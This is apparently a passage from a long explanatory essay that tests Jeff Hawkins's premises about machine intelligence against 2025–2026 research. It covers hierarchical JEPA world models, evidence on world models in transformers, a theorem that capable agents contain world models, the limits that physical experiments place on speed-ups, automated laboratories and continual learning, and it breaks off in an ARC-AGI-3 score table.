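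H-JEPA, which LeCun and others at AMI published in October 2026, stacks several JEPAs. The top level plans in long steps towards the goal. Its first predicted state becomes a subgoal for the level below, and so on down to the bottom level, which chooses the movements. In the most striking test, a simulated four-legged "ant" had to walk through a maze to a place shown in a picture. A three-level model succeeded 73% of the time, compared with 18% for a single-level model, and used less computation for planning.

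Zhang and colleagues suggest that the gain occurs because the higher levels provide a better measure of how close the ant is to its goal, and because subgoals break a long task into easier parts. To separate these effects, they also tested planners that worked only at the bottom level but measured the distance to the goal at a higher one. The table shows the best result from these planners for each model.

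| Levels in the model | Bottom-level planning, distance measured higher up | Planning at every level |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 31% | 39% |
| 3 | 22% | 73% |
| 4 | 27% | 63% |

The better measure of distance accounts for most of the improvement over 18% with two levels, but with three levels, nearly all of the improvement appears only when the higher levels also plan.

H-JEPA is also relevant to Hawkins's theory because training produced something that works rather like a map in its higher levels, although nobody built in a reference frame. Those levels lost most of the detail about the ant's legs but kept its position in the maze. The legs swing many times faster than the ant changes position, so a level that predicts far ahead cannot predict them, and training favours dropping what a level cannot predict. In the three-level model that the researchers mapped, distances at the higher levels increased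 smoothly along the corridors, following the route round the walls.

The results have limits. Researchers trained a separate model for each simulated environment, with a fixed camera and background, so each model covers a very small world. Three levels did badly at pushing a T-shaped block, probably because the recordings were too short to provide enough training data. The basic method failed completely on videos of real robots in many different rooms, because the encoder kept information about the room, which is easy to predict, and dropped information about the robot. The researchers fixed this by also training the model to infer which action had taken place between two images. But they scored the resulting plans only by comparing them with the paths human operators had taken, and they name control of a physical robot as the next step.

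Other work from October 2026 also reports large gains. In *Hierarchical World Models with Implicit Dynamics*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) report that a two-level design performed 135% better than planning with a single-level world model. In *LeWAM*, Balestriero (2026) trained the world model together with a component that proposes actions. Compared with earlier JEPAs, this raised success from 28.6% to 89.7% on tasks with a lot of physical contact, and from 10.9% to 46.2% on long tasks, though more than half of those still failed. *WARP-JEPA* (2026) describes a weakness specific to hierarchies, which is that a wrong subgoal at the top misdirects every level below it.

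A world model that predicts well can still fail at longer-range planning. In the hobby project *LeMario*, Bai (2026) trained a small JEPA on the video game Super Mario Bros. It predicted five steps ahead better than strong baselines, and a planner using it could move Mario to within a few pixels of a nearby target. When Bai moved the target further into the level, the planner could not reliably get Mario over the first major obstacle.

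### Do language models have world models?

A language model does not receive images of a maze or move legs, so it is less clear that it could have a world model. Sceptics have called language models "stochastic parrots" that repeat likely sequences of words without understanding what the words refer to. Hawkins has a similar view of chatbots.

The first strong evidence against this came from the board game Othello. In *Emergent World Representations* (2023), Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, on lists of Othello moves. The training data didn't include the board or the rules. The researchers then trained a much simpler network, called a probe, which could identify the position of the pieces from the transformer's internal activity. When they altered that activity to represent a different position, the transformer's predicted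 moves changed to match, which suggests that it was using the information. Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark later found that the internal activity of a language model trained only on text encodes the geographical coordinates of places.

These findings make the parrot description hard to defend in its simplest form. They do not show a world model in the formal sense, however, because such a model must predict how an action will change the current position, not just map it. A probe can also find information that the network never uses. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) describes a divided literature, with evidence of internal maps on one side and failures to track a changing situation on the other.

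Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, devised a stricter test, reasoning that scientists show their understanding by applying it to a new problem with little data. Kepler could predict the planets' orbits, but Newton's laws also explained the forces behind them and applied to other problems. The researchers trained a transformer to predict the positions of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions were almost perfect, with an *R*² above 0.9999, where 1 means no error.

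They then trained the same network a little further to predict the force on each planet, and searched for the formula that best fit its predictions. Newton's law says that the force is proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance between them. On five different samples of solar systems, the network's predictions matched five different formulas, all of them wrong. Three did not include distance. The predictions of a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities matched Newton's law every time.

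Vafa and colleagues found something similar in Othello. They gave a trained network arbitrary yes-or-no labels for a few board positions, then checked whether it gave the same answer for two sequences of moves that led to the same board. A transformer trained on millions of games was no better at this than one not trained on Othello, and it was worse at telling different boards apart. When they trained another type of network to reconstruct the board, its boards often had the wrong pieces but still allowed exactly the same legal moves as the real ones. The network had apparently learned just enough about the board to do the task it was trained on.

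This is good evidence that accurate prediction does not guarantee an understanding of what produces the data. It is weaker evidence about the language models people use in 2026, because the planetary transformer had 109 million adjustable values, about as many as a small language model from 2019, and was trained only on lists of coordinates.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, found that the failure was not inherent to transformers. The earlier network had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated each bin as a separate word, so it began with no information about which bins were close together. Even after training, its internal map of space was distorted, and a network without accurate distances cannot learn a law that depends on distance. Liu and colleagues used continuous numbers instead, and added noise during training to make the network less sensitive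 to its own small errors. The transformer then learned to fit ellipses to the orbits, as Kepler had.

A further change moved the transformer from a Keplerian model to a Newtonian one. In Newtonian mechanics, a planet's next position depends only on its current motion, which can be calculated from its last two positions if they are close enough in time. When Liu and colleagues restricted the transformer to the most recent positions, it could no longer fit a curve to a long history, and it developed an internal representation of the forces. The researchers knew in advance what kind of law they wanted, which made it easier to choose the right restriction. Their result shows that a general-purpose network can learn the underlying law, but not how often one will do so when nobody knows the law beforehand.

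### What a capable agent must have learned

Agents have to achieve goals as well as predict, which raises the separate question of whether they need a world model. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model and that intelligent behaviour could emerge without internal representations. But Richens and colleagues at Google DeepMind proved that any agent that can achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned an accurate model of its environment, and that an outsider can recover this model from the agent's choices alone.

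The robot at the ramp shows how the proof works. An outsider who cannot see inside the robot wants to know how likely it is to get up the ramp, so the outsider offers it two ways to succeed. It can press a red button and get up the ramp more than five times in ten tries, or press a green button and get up at most five times in ten. If the true chance is 60%, the red option succeeds 63% of the time, so a competent robot presses red. The outsider then changes the dividing line from five to six. The green option now succeeds 62% of the time, so the robot should press green. From this switch, the outsider can infer that the robot's choices reflect a success rate of about 60%. The same procedure works for every other action in every other state.

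The accuracy depends on two properties of the agent. One is *n*, the largest number of subgoals it can handle in sequence. The other is its failure rate *δ*: on every goal of that length or shorter, its chance of success must be at least 1 − *δ* times the best possible. If *P* is the true probability of a result and *P̂* is the estimate that the outsider recovers, then

|*P̂* − *P*| ≤ √( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*)) ).

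For the ramp, with *P* = 0.6, a perfect agent that can handle 101 subgoals must reveal the probability to within 0.07. An agent with a failure rate of one half must reveal it to within 0.10 if it can handle 101 subgoals, and to within 0.01 if it can handle 10,001. So even an unreliable agent must contain an accurate model if it can pursue long enough goals.

Richens and colleagues also tested the method on agents in a small artificial environment with 20 states and five actions. These agents failed completely at some goals, so the guarantee did not apply to them. The recovered models were still accurate on average, and they improved as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

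The theorem assumes a finite environment in which the agent can get from any state to any other, and an agent that sees the whole state and never acts at random. It does not apply to agents that optimize only for the immediate result of their next action, and the researchers prove that such agents need no world model. An agent's world model can also be inaccurate for rare events, because the relative error can be very large when *P* is close to zero. The proof shows only that the information is present in the agent's choices, not that the agent uses it to plan.

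Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removed the last two assumptions. The extended theorem covers agents that see only part of the state, and agents that act partly at random if their failure rate is below one half. It also needs a smaller range of goals. But both versions of the theorem assume that the environment's probabilities never change, whereas Hawkins's fourth premise is that the real world changes constantly.

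Neither theorem applies directly to a plain language model, which predicts text and pursues no goals in an environment. Both are more relevant to the agents that companies now build from language models. If such an agent reliably completes long and varied tasks in a large software project, for example, that is some evidence that it has learned how the project behaves, even if it was trained only on text and code. The evidence is not conclusive, because nobody has shown that these agents meet the theorems' conditions.

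The theorem supports Hawkins's first premise, since it implies that no agent can gain general ability without learning a model of the world. Richens and colleagues also agree with part of his second premise, arguing that agents will need to do some of their learning on the job and that the speed of interaction with the environment limits this. But the theorem applies to any internal design, with or without reference frames. It also makes an agent's performance evidence that it has a world model, whereas Hawkins does not accept performance as the test.

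### Internal workings or performance?

In *A Thousand Brains*, Hawkins argues that people should judge whether a machine is intelligent by how it learns and stores knowledge. He looks for reference frames and sensors that the machine can move. By this standard Monty is more intelligent than a program that beats every human at Go, although Monty can do little except recognise household objects. The opposing view is that a machine is intelligent if it does everything an intelligent being can do, however it works inside.

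The planetary transformer supports part of Hawkins's position, because anyone who judged it by its predictions alone would have wrongly concluded that it had learned how gravity works. Internal structure also affects later performance. In the Othello experiments, the networks that kept better track of the board learned new tasks about it more easily, such as judging which colour had more pieces.

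But Vafa and colleagues found the transformer's weakness by giving it a new task and looking at its answers, and the theorem also relies entirely on observed choices. So a broad enough test of performance can reveal much about what a system has learned. Narrow tests are less reliable, especially when they resemble the training. Performance can also understate what a system knows, since an agent may have a good world model but plan badly with it. Examining the system's internals helps in those cases.

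Reference frames are a more doubtful requirement than a world model. H-JEPA's map of the maze and the geographical coordinates inside language models suggest that networks can learn to represent locations without being designed to. Hawkins could reply that these maps are cruder than the ones he attributes to cortical columns and don't support fast learning of new objects. Researchers can test the claim about learning speed by comparing how quickly different systems learn something new, as Leadholm and colleagues did with Monty and the vision transformers.

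Hawkins requires movable sensors, but the movement can be virtual, such as following links on the web. So an agent that explores a world generated by Genie 4 can also qualify, though it will learn about physics only as accurately as Genie 4 imitates it.

The choice of standard matters less for whether AI will outpace people at real work. A company that replaces its accountants with software will care whether the accounts are right, and a machine with no reference frames could still be dangerous. Hawkins's standard is useful here only as far as it predicts where machines will fail. It implies that systems without the right internal structure will do well on familiar tasks but badly when they have to learn something new from a few examples. If they keep succeeding at learning from a few examples, their lack of brain-like reference frames will be little reason to expect people to stay ahead.

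## How far the physical world limits the speed of learning

A machine with an ideal internal design would still start with no knowledge. Hawkins's second premise is that it would have to learn mostly by interacting with the physical world, where events happen at the same pace however fast the machine computes. How much this slows the machine down varies by field and can be estimated with simple arithmetic.

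### Planets, helicopters, factories and rats

In *A Thousand Brains*, Hawkins supports the premise with several cases in which learning is slow for different reasons. Astronomers find many planets around other stars by watching for the slight dimming when a planet passes in front of its star. A planet with a year as long as Earth's does this only once a year, so it takes at least two years to see three passes. Helicopter pilots have to practise to learn how small movements of the controls change the flight. People who run chip factories need years of experience because production can go wrong in subtle ways that a book would not teach them.

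Hawkins takes his fullest example from his own field, neuroscience. He argues that AI neuroscientists could not have repeated decades of brain research in less than an hour, even if they thought a million times faster than people. His theory depended on results from hundreds of laboratories, and some experiments involve training rats, a process nobody can speed up. He adds that his team's software simulations take days to run, but this is a weaker example because a faster computer would shorten them.

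He makes exceptions for mathematics and for a bot that explores the web, which can learn as quickly as it can follow links and open files. In *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, Zitnik (2026) notes that in mathematics and in searches for better computer programs, a machine can check a candidate solution at almost no cost, often as soon as it has produced one. In biomedicine, each test is slow and expensive and gives only part of the answer. This difference helps explain the exception for mathematics, and why so many of AI's most striking results in 2026 were in that field.

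### A formula for partial speed-ups

Suppose that thinking takes up a share *p* of the time a project needs, and that a machine thinks *s* times faster than people while everything else takes as long as before. If the original project took one unit of time, the physical work still takes 1 − *p*, and the thinking now takes *p*/*s*. Dividing the old time by the new time gives

overall gain = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*).

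Speeding up one part of a process speeds up the whole only to the extent that the other parts allow, which computer engineers call Amdahl's law. Suppose a ten-month project consists of nine months of thinking and one month of laboratory work. A machine that thinks a million times faster finishes the thinking in about 24 seconds, but the laboratory work still takes a month, so the whole project goes only about ten times faster.

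| Share of time spent thinking | Gain if thinking is 10 times faster | 100 times faster | A million times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.37 | 1.42 | 1.43 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

If people in a field spend a fraction *p* of their time thinking, faster thinking alone can speed up their work by a factor of at most 1/(1 − *p*). In a field where thinking takes 30% of the time, a machine that thinks ten times faster than people gets nearly all the available benefit, and further speed adds little. A thousandfold gain would require a field in which people spend at least 99.9% of their time thinking.

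This supports Hawkins's claim that a millionfold increase in thinking speed would not produce a millionfold increase in knowledge. But the formula assumes the machine carries out the same physical steps as people, in the same order and at the same speed. A machine that could think almost instantly would have good reason to organise the work differently.

### Experiments in parallel and in sequence

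Suppose a project requires 30 weeks of thinking and 70 experiments that take a week each. People who run the experiments one at a time need 100 weeks, and a machine that does the thinking in almost no time still needs about 70. A laboratory with enough equipment could run all the experiments in the same week if none depends on the results of another, or it might run them in seven rounds of ten if some do.

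| Arrangement of the 70 experiments | People | Machine | Machine's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| One at a time | 100 weeks | 70 weeks | 1.4 times |
| Seven rounds of ten | 37 weeks | 7 weeks | 5.3 times |
| All at once | 31 weeks | 1 week | 31 times |

More equipment helps both people and the machine, but it helps the machine far more, because once experiments are quick, people spend most of their time thinking. The machine can learn no faster than the longest chain of experiments in which each depends on the one before allows.

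Such a chain is hard to shorten. In principle, a laboratory could prepare for every result by running all the follow-up experiments in advance. If each experiment has two possible results, covering every path through a chain of ten takes 1,023 experiments. If each has ten possible results, it takes more than a billion. This approach is impossible when one experiment uses something that an earlier one produces, such as a new strain of mice.

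Hawkins's planet example includes both situations. One telescope can watch many thousands of stars at once, so astronomers can search for many planets in parallel, but they cannot make a planet complete its orbit sooner.

### Simulators and copies

Hawkins accepts that a machine could in theory learn to fly a helicopter faster by practising in a simulator than by flying a real one, but says it would still take time. This is a significant concession, because the speed of a simulator depends on the computer that runs it. Practice in a simulator is therefore part of the work that faster hardware can speed up, which means a larger *p* in the formula. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that good simulations could often replace physical experiments in fields such as materials science, robotics and the study of how drugs move through the body.

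A simulator is only as good as the knowledge and data behind it. Engineers understand the physics of flight well enough to build useful flight simulators. To build one that taught the whole job of running a chip factory, they would first have to learn about the subtle faults in a real factory. Simulators can still produce new knowledge when people know the rules but have not worked out all the consequences, as with Go, but discovering unknown rules requires physical experiments.

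Copying a trained machine, as Hawkins suggests for his construction robots, is another way around the limit. A person takes decades to learn a model of the world and can't transfer it to anyone else. Only the first machine has to learn its model at the speed the physical world allows, because its copies start with that model.

Copies can also learn at the same time. If a thousand copies each fly a helicopter for a month, together they collect about 83 years of experience. Developers can pool it by training one model on recordings of every flight, provided the training method can use that much data. Human pilots can read about each other's flights, but they still have to practice for themselves.

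Pooling experience helps less with learning about slow processes. If a rotor part usually wears out after two years, a thousand copies that each watch a new part for a month will probably see a few early failures, but they will not learn how the part behaves after two years. Pooling also requires equipment for each copy. A company might afford a thousand helicopters, but nobody can give a thousand trainees a chip factory each. So for skills like flying, copying mostly makes money the limit instead of time, but learning about slow processes is still limited by time.

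### Learning more from each observation

A machine might also need fewer observations than people do. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *That Alien Message* (2008) makes this argument through a story about a world where the average IQ is 140. The stars begin to flicker in a pattern that carries one bit per second. After a month and a half, people have received about four million bits, which form a single picture of another universe. Another picture follows every ten years. By the third, people have a good idea of the other universe's geometry and laws of motion, and the later pictures add little.

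Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, concludes that even Einstein used only a tiny part of the information in his data. He suggests that a superintelligence with a webcam would already be considering Einstein's theory of gravity after three frames of a falling apple, though perhaps not as its leading theory.

Yudkowsky is right that the theoretical limit is very far away. On average, one bit can rule out at most half of the remaining possibilities, so 20 well-chosen bits could pick out one hypothesis from about a million. A few seconds of video contain millions of bits.

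But he also says that repeated information adds nothing, and that a bit carries no information about a quantity it isn't correlated with. These limits matter more in practice. Newton's and Einstein's predictions for an apple's motion differ by roughly one part in a billion, which is far too small for a webcam to detect. A brilliant machine might think of both theories, but the video would not help it choose between them. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, describes the same problem in particle physics in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). Ingenious people there have produced many theories but lack the data to decide which is right. He doubts that superintelligent physicists would do drastically better, except perhaps by getting a bigger particle accelerator built sooner.

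Today's AI systems are also far from Yudkowsky's ideal. They usually need many more examples than people do to learn something new. But Monty can recognise about half of its objects after a single view, which suggests that better designs could narrow the gap, at least for solid shapes.

Researchers have measured a more modest gain from choosing experiments well. In a self-driving laboratory, an algorithm chooses each experiment and robots carry it out. *Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs* (Adesiji, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the performance of such algorithms and found that reference methods needed a median of 6 times as many experiments to reach a given result. The gain tended to be larger when there were more variables to adjust. However, the usual reference method was to pick experiments at random, and an experienced chemist would probably do better than that.

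The figure also measures the number of experiments, not the time they take. Suppose a random search needs 60 experiments and an algorithm needs 10. The algorithm needs fewer because it learns from each result before choosing the next experiment, so it has to run them one after another. A laboratory with 60 sets of equipment could finish the random search in one round. The algorithm would use much less material but take ten times as long, unless it chose its experiments in batches.

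### Data that people have already recorded

Some of the physical work is already done, because people have recorded far more data than anyone has fully analysed. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) gives an early example from 1986, when Don Swanson linked fish oil to Raynaud's syndrome, a disorder of the circulation. He combined research on fish oil and blood viscosity with separate research on Raynaud's and blood viscosity. No publication had connected fish oil and Raynaud's directly. Amodei gives the example of CRISPR, a part of the bacterial immune system. Scientists had known about it since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. A machine that had read everything might find many more such connections without waiting for new experiments.

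Protein structure prediction shows how useful recorded data can be. A protein is a long chain of amino acids that folds into a complicated shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. Finding a shape by experiment is slow. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 learned to predict shapes from amino acid sequences, using structures that laboratories had worked out over decades. According to King, AlphaFold's public database contains predicted structures for more than 200 million proteins. Forethought estimates that achieving the same by experiment would in some ways have taken millions of researcher-years.

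AlphaFold 2 is an awkward case for Hawkins because it learned to predict protein shapes from recorded measurements, without sensors of its own. In *A Thousand Brains*, Hawkins imagined a machine with tiny sensors inside a cell, which would learn a protein's shape by moving over it as a finger moves over a coffee cup. That machine would also have prodded and repaired proteins, which AlphaFold cannot do.

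Those measurements still required an enormous amount of physical work, and AlphaFold 2 could succeed only because laboratories had done that work and shared the results. Many fields have no comparable collection of data. Amodei, who used to work in biology, says biologists have plenty of data but little that clearly isolates the effect they want to study. Predicting a protein's shape is also only one step towards a medicine, and later steps include trials in people.

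### What automated laboratories have achieved

Automated laboratories test the premise more directly because they speed up the physical work itself. *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* (Smith, Wong and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks connected the language model GPT-5 to a robotic laboratory to find a cheaper way to make a protein in a mixture of chemicals and cell extract, rather than in living cells. GPT-5 designed the mixtures, robots prepared and measured them, and GPT-5 used the results to design the next round.

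In six months, the laboratory tested 29,527 different mixtures in six rounds. The best one produced the protein for $422 per gram, 40% less than the $698 for the best published method, and its yield was 27% higher.

Each mixture had to incubate for about 20 hours. Incubating them one after another would have taken 67 years, but they ran in parallel. Six rounds of 20 hours add up to five days, which is less than 3% of the six months. Most of the delay came from the limited number of machines and the time people needed to prepare supplies, obtain new chemicals, correct solutions that the robots could not dispense accurately, and improve the cell extract. Engineers and better equipment can reduce these delays. The five days are much closer to a true physical limit, and a better AI model could shorten them only by needing fewer rounds.

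The result was only partly due to GPT-5. Before the fourth round, people gave it internet access and a paper describing the best published method, and switched to a better DNA template. The comparison used published figures for the older method, and the experiment used only one protein, a common test case.

OpenAI says that automated laboratories can run thousands of reactions in the time a human team might run dozens, and that the cost of chemicals then becomes the limiting factor. Sisson similarly reported in *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed* (June 2026) that the A-Lab in Berkeley, California, which makes new materials, goes through cycles of experiments roughly 100 times faster than a human researcher.

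The A-Lab's record also shows why speed is not enough. In 2023 its researchers reported in *Nature* that it had made dozens of new materials within days. Other scientists then questioned whether the materials were new and whether the data supported the claims, and the journal later published a correction. Checking results also takes time, and if people have to do it, that step has not become faster.

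Machines can now do much of the scientific reasoning as well. King describes Adam, a robot that studied yeast in the 2000s, as the first machine to make new scientific discoveries by forming hypotheses and testing them in physical experiments. In September 2026, Chalmers University of Technology's *Från hypotes och experiment till nya upptäckter* described an updated version of Adam's successor, Eve. The updated Eve uses language models to identify questions about yeast, propose experiments and evaluate the results, but this does not make the yeast grow any faster.

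Faster laboratory work also has a limited effect on how soon people benefit. *AI4X Roadmap* (2025) says that self-driving laboratories have cut cycles of experiments in materials science from months to days, but that a laboratory discovery typically takes 10 to 20 years to become a commercial product. If laboratory research took 3 years out of 15, for example, making it instantaneous would only shorten the process to 12 years.

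### Amodei's limits on the returns to intelligence

Amodei expects far more from AI than Hawkins did, but he agrees that the physical world constrains it. He asks how much extra intelligence helps when other things are in short supply. An air force with no spare planes, for example, gains nothing from more pilots. He lists five things that can limit what intelligence can achieve.

- The outside world has its own speed, and experiments often have to follow one another.
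- The necessary data may not exist.
- Some systems are so complex or chaotic that nobody can predict them much better than people already do.
- Laws, habits and ethical rules restrict what anyone may do.
- The laws of physics set absolute limits.

The first two largely restate Hawkins's premise. Amodei adds that many of the limits loosen over time because intelligence can change the experiments. For example, researchers might develop a test on cells that replaces a months-long experiment on animals.

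Amodei argues that clinical trials, for example, are slow partly because most new drugs barely work, so researchers need many patients to detect the benefit. As a rule, the number of patients needed falls with the square of the size of the effect, so a drug with three times the effect needs about one ninth as many. Better drugs would therefore need smaller and often quicker trials. Regulators approved the first mRNA vaccines for COVID-19 in nine months, much faster than usual. But even with better drugs, long-term side effects would still take a long time to appear.

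Amodei, whose company sells AI, says his guess is that powerful AI could speed up biology at least tenfold, fitting 50 to 100 years of progress into five to ten. He reasons that most progress comes from a small number of discoveries, such as CRISPR and better microscopes, that these depend mainly on skill, and that people could pursue many of them in parallel. But he strongly doubts that AI could achieve a century of progress in one year, because some experiments have to follow others and not everything works the first time. In the formula, a tenfold gain means that the unavoidable physical steps take about a tenth of the time the whole process takes now. Nobody has measured this share for biology.

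Forethought also expects a century of technological progress in a decade, and allows for physical obstacles by assuming that researchers would need ten times as much thinking. This assumption is hard to reconcile with the formula, which limits the gain from extra thinking to 1/(1 − *p*). The extra thinking would have to reduce the physical work, by producing better experiments, more useful simulations or robots that build more laboratories. Forethought expects all three, but gives no measurements showing that they would be enough.

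A stronger argument from Forethought is that even if medicine and particle physics made no progress, rapid progress in mathematics, computer science and other fields that rely on simulation could still bring the average across fields to a century's worth. That would do little for someone waiting for a cure, but the slowest fields would not hold back the others.

### Speed and the level machines can reach

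Hawkins's second premise still holds as a limit on speed in fields that depend on long chains of slow experiments, so a machine could not master neuroscience in an afternoon. The limit is much weaker for skills that machines can practise in a good simulator, and weaker still for mathematics and much of software, where a machine can check its own work almost at once.

Even a strong physical limit only slows a machine's learning, without capping how much it can eventually learn. The formula compares how long people and machines take to reach the same result. A machine that has to wait two years for data on a planet will have it after two years, and human astronomers have to wait just as long. If machines worked ten times faster than people in some experimental science, they could do a century of human work in ten years without breaking any physical limit. Hawkins therefore needs another reason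 to think that machines could not build a lasting lead, and his reason is that the world keeps changing.

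## Whether a changing world denies machines a lasting lead

Two of Hawkins's premises concern change. The fourth is about knowledge, which keeps growing. Hawkins imagines that scientists discover a form of quantum communication that sends messages instantly across vast distances, and that at first only they know about it. (Known physics forbids instant messages, but any surprising experimental result would illustrate the point.) The fifth premise is about tasks. Because most tasks keep changing, Hawkins says, "no human or machine can have a permanent advantage on any task".

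In the example, whoever runs the experiment gets a head start, but the experimenter need not be a person. In the protein experiments that GPT-5 directed, for example, the model received the results of each round. The head start also ends when the discoverers publish and others catch up. A machine that reads every paper on the day it appears would be behind only while the discovery was secret or depended on laboratory skills that nobody had written down.

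### A lead in learning

Suppose a country rewrites its tax code every January. An accounting program that mastered last year's code loses its advantage on New Year's Day. But if the program needs one day to learn the new code and human accountants need three months, it will be ahead for most of the first quarter of every year and level with them for the rest. Hawkins's premise rules out only a permanent advantage on any one version of the code. The program would still have a permanent advantage in learning new versions, and its clients would never have a reason to prefer a human.

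Whether a task counts as static also depends on how someone describes it. The tax code changes every year, but the job of reading a new code and applying it to a client's accounts has changed much less. If that job is fairly static, by Hawkins's own reasoning a machine could stay ahead at it indefinitely. Hawkins could answer that no such general skill exists, because every new subject requires its own slow experience. That answer would depend on his second premise, about the pace of the physical world, which is weak for tax law but strong for chip factories.

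### A toy model of a changing task

An invented model can show how much depends on the speed of learning. A task changes completely every *T* days. At each change everyone's skill drops to zero, then climbs back towards 1, which stands for full mastery. After *t* days the skill is 1 − e^(−*t*/*τ*), where *τ* is the learner's time constant: a learner regains about 63% of full skill in *τ* days. Averaged over the life of one version,

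average skill = 1 − (*τ*/*T*)(1 − e^(−*T*/*τ*)).

If the task changes every 50 days, a slow learner with *τ* = 100 averages 0.21 and a fast learner with *τ* = 10 averages 0.80.

The comparison also includes a frozen machine, which cannot learn in use. Its developers release a new one every 180 days, on dates unrelated to changes in the task, and each release has fully mastered the version of the task current on that day. On average, a release comes halfway through the life of a task version, so the machine is perfect for 25 days and useless for the next 155, for an average of 25/180, or about 0.14. The table adds other rates of change and a frozen machine with more frequent releases.

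| Task changes every | Slow learner (*τ* = 100) | Fast learner (*τ* = 10) | Frozen, released every 180 days | Frozen, released every 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.03 | 0.17 |
| 50 days | 0.21 | 0.80 | 0.14 | 0.70 |
| 500 days | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.82 | 0.97 |

Hawkins's premise describes the frozen machine with rare releases quite well. That machine is flawless on release day, but when the task changes every 50 days, it does worse over time than a slow learner. For a machine that learns quickly, the premise supports the opposite conclusion, because faster change increases its relative advantage over a slow learner. The fast learner's average is only 1.2 times the slow learner's when the task changes every 500 days, but nearly four times when it changes every 50 days and nearly eight times when it changes every 10.

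A complete reset is an extreme assumption. If nine tenths of a job stays the same and only one tenth changes every 50 days, the slow learner averages 0.92, the fast learner 0.98 and the frozen machine with rare releases 0.91. In such a job, a machine that never learned in use could still win by being faster or cheaper at the part that stays the same. The model also assumes that everyone can start learning on the day of the change, which isn't true when the change is a secret discovery.

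So the strength of the fourth and fifth premises depends mostly on continual learning, particularly on whether AI systems are more like the frozen machine or the fast learner.

### How AI systems adapt after release

*Continual Learning Exam* (2026), which introduces a benchmark for this ability, describes all learning from experience with one formula:

(*θ*′, *s*′) = *U*(*θ*, *s*, *e*).

Here *θ* is the model's parameters, which developers adjust in training, and *s* is everything the system stores outside them, such as notes and reusable programs. The updating procedure *U* takes *θ*, *s* and some new experience *e*, and produces new versions of *θ* and *s*. Developers normally freeze *θ* when they release a model, so a system in use can change only *s*.

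The simplest adaptation happens within a conversation. A language model's answers depend on its current input, so a user can paste in a new tax rule and the model can apply it in the next answer. The model's parameters do not change, so the rule is lost when the conversation ends unless another program saves it.

An external memory can save what an agent learns. *Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) tested one on 97 simulated requests to a bank whose policies were spread over about 700 documents. After each conversation, the agent wrote down one rule in the form "when this happens, do that", which it could search for later. When the agent learned only whether it had succeeded, the open model Mistral Large solved 1.6 times as many tasks as it did without a memory. When it also saw the correct sequence of actions after a failure, it solved 2.6 times as many. With these corrections,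 Claude Sonnet 5, a stronger model, went from solving 24.8% of the tasks to 39.7%.

Tablan and colleagues work for the company that makes the memory system. Their agents also faced each of the 97 tasks four times, so a stored rule could contain the answer to the task that had produced it. The results are therefore stronger evidence that agents can stop repeating mistakes, which is useful in a bank, than that they can cope with a policy they have never seen. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) argues that researchers should check how each revised note affects other kinds of task, since a rule that improves one may harm another. Notes can also leave out information, and Tablan and colleagues cite an experiment in which compressing an agent's history lost 60% of the facts in it.

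Retraining changes a model's parameters. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI for robots and other machines, describes the usual cycle. Developers log successes, failures and the times a person had to take over. They look for situations the system handles poorly, collect more experience of them and update the model offline. Then they test the new version on old and new tasks, check that it is still safe, and release it only if it passes.

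All this takes less time than the toy model's 180 days might suggest. OpenAI had released GPT-5.6 Sol by July 2026, GPT-6 Astra by September and GPT-6.2 Astra by early December, or roughly one model every 75 days. In the toy model, a frozen machine released that often averages 0.33 on a task that changes every 50 days, above the slow learner's 0.21. Real releases are less up to date than those in the toy model, because a model's training data can stop months before its release.

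A few researchers let the parameters change while the system is in use. One difficulty is that an agent can attempt a task many times in training, whereas a user judges one result and moves on. *Agent Learning from Single-Feedback Deployment Experience* (2026) addresses this by saving a snapshot of the agent's working environment and letting the agent practise afterwards in isolated copies. That works for a folder of files, but not for a customer, whose state can't be saved and restored. In *CLaaS*, Fallah, Naihin and colleagues (2026) stored an agent's experiences and trained on them repeatedly in the background while the agent kept working. Compared with learning inside the conversation, this carried over better to later tasks and caused less forgetting. They tested it on a single adversarial task, so it isn't yet clear that it would work for an accountant's or an engineer's whole job.

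### Learning an unfamiliar game

Researchers can measure learning speed most cleanly by giving people and machines tasks that are new to both. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark launched in March 2026 by the ARC Prize Foundation, does this with small turn-based games. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues write that the player receives a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and a list of permitted actions, but no rules or stated goal. The player has to experiment to work out what the cells represent and what counts as winning.

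The score depends on how many actions the player needs. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that about 500 members of the public, not chosen for skill at puzzles, played the games first. The baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it, and a system scores 100% if it completes every level in that many actions or fewer. The original baseline was the second-best human's action count, but ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that this rewarded luck. The newer baseline is easier to match, so the earliest scores may not be strictly comparable with later ones.

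The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that every leading model scored below 1% at launch. The table shows the scores since then. The December scores are from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. In the standard set-up, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The provider's set-up also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and compresses long conversations.

| 2026 | System | Standard set-up | Provider's set-up |
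|---|---|---|---|
| March | Best model at launch | 0.5% | – |
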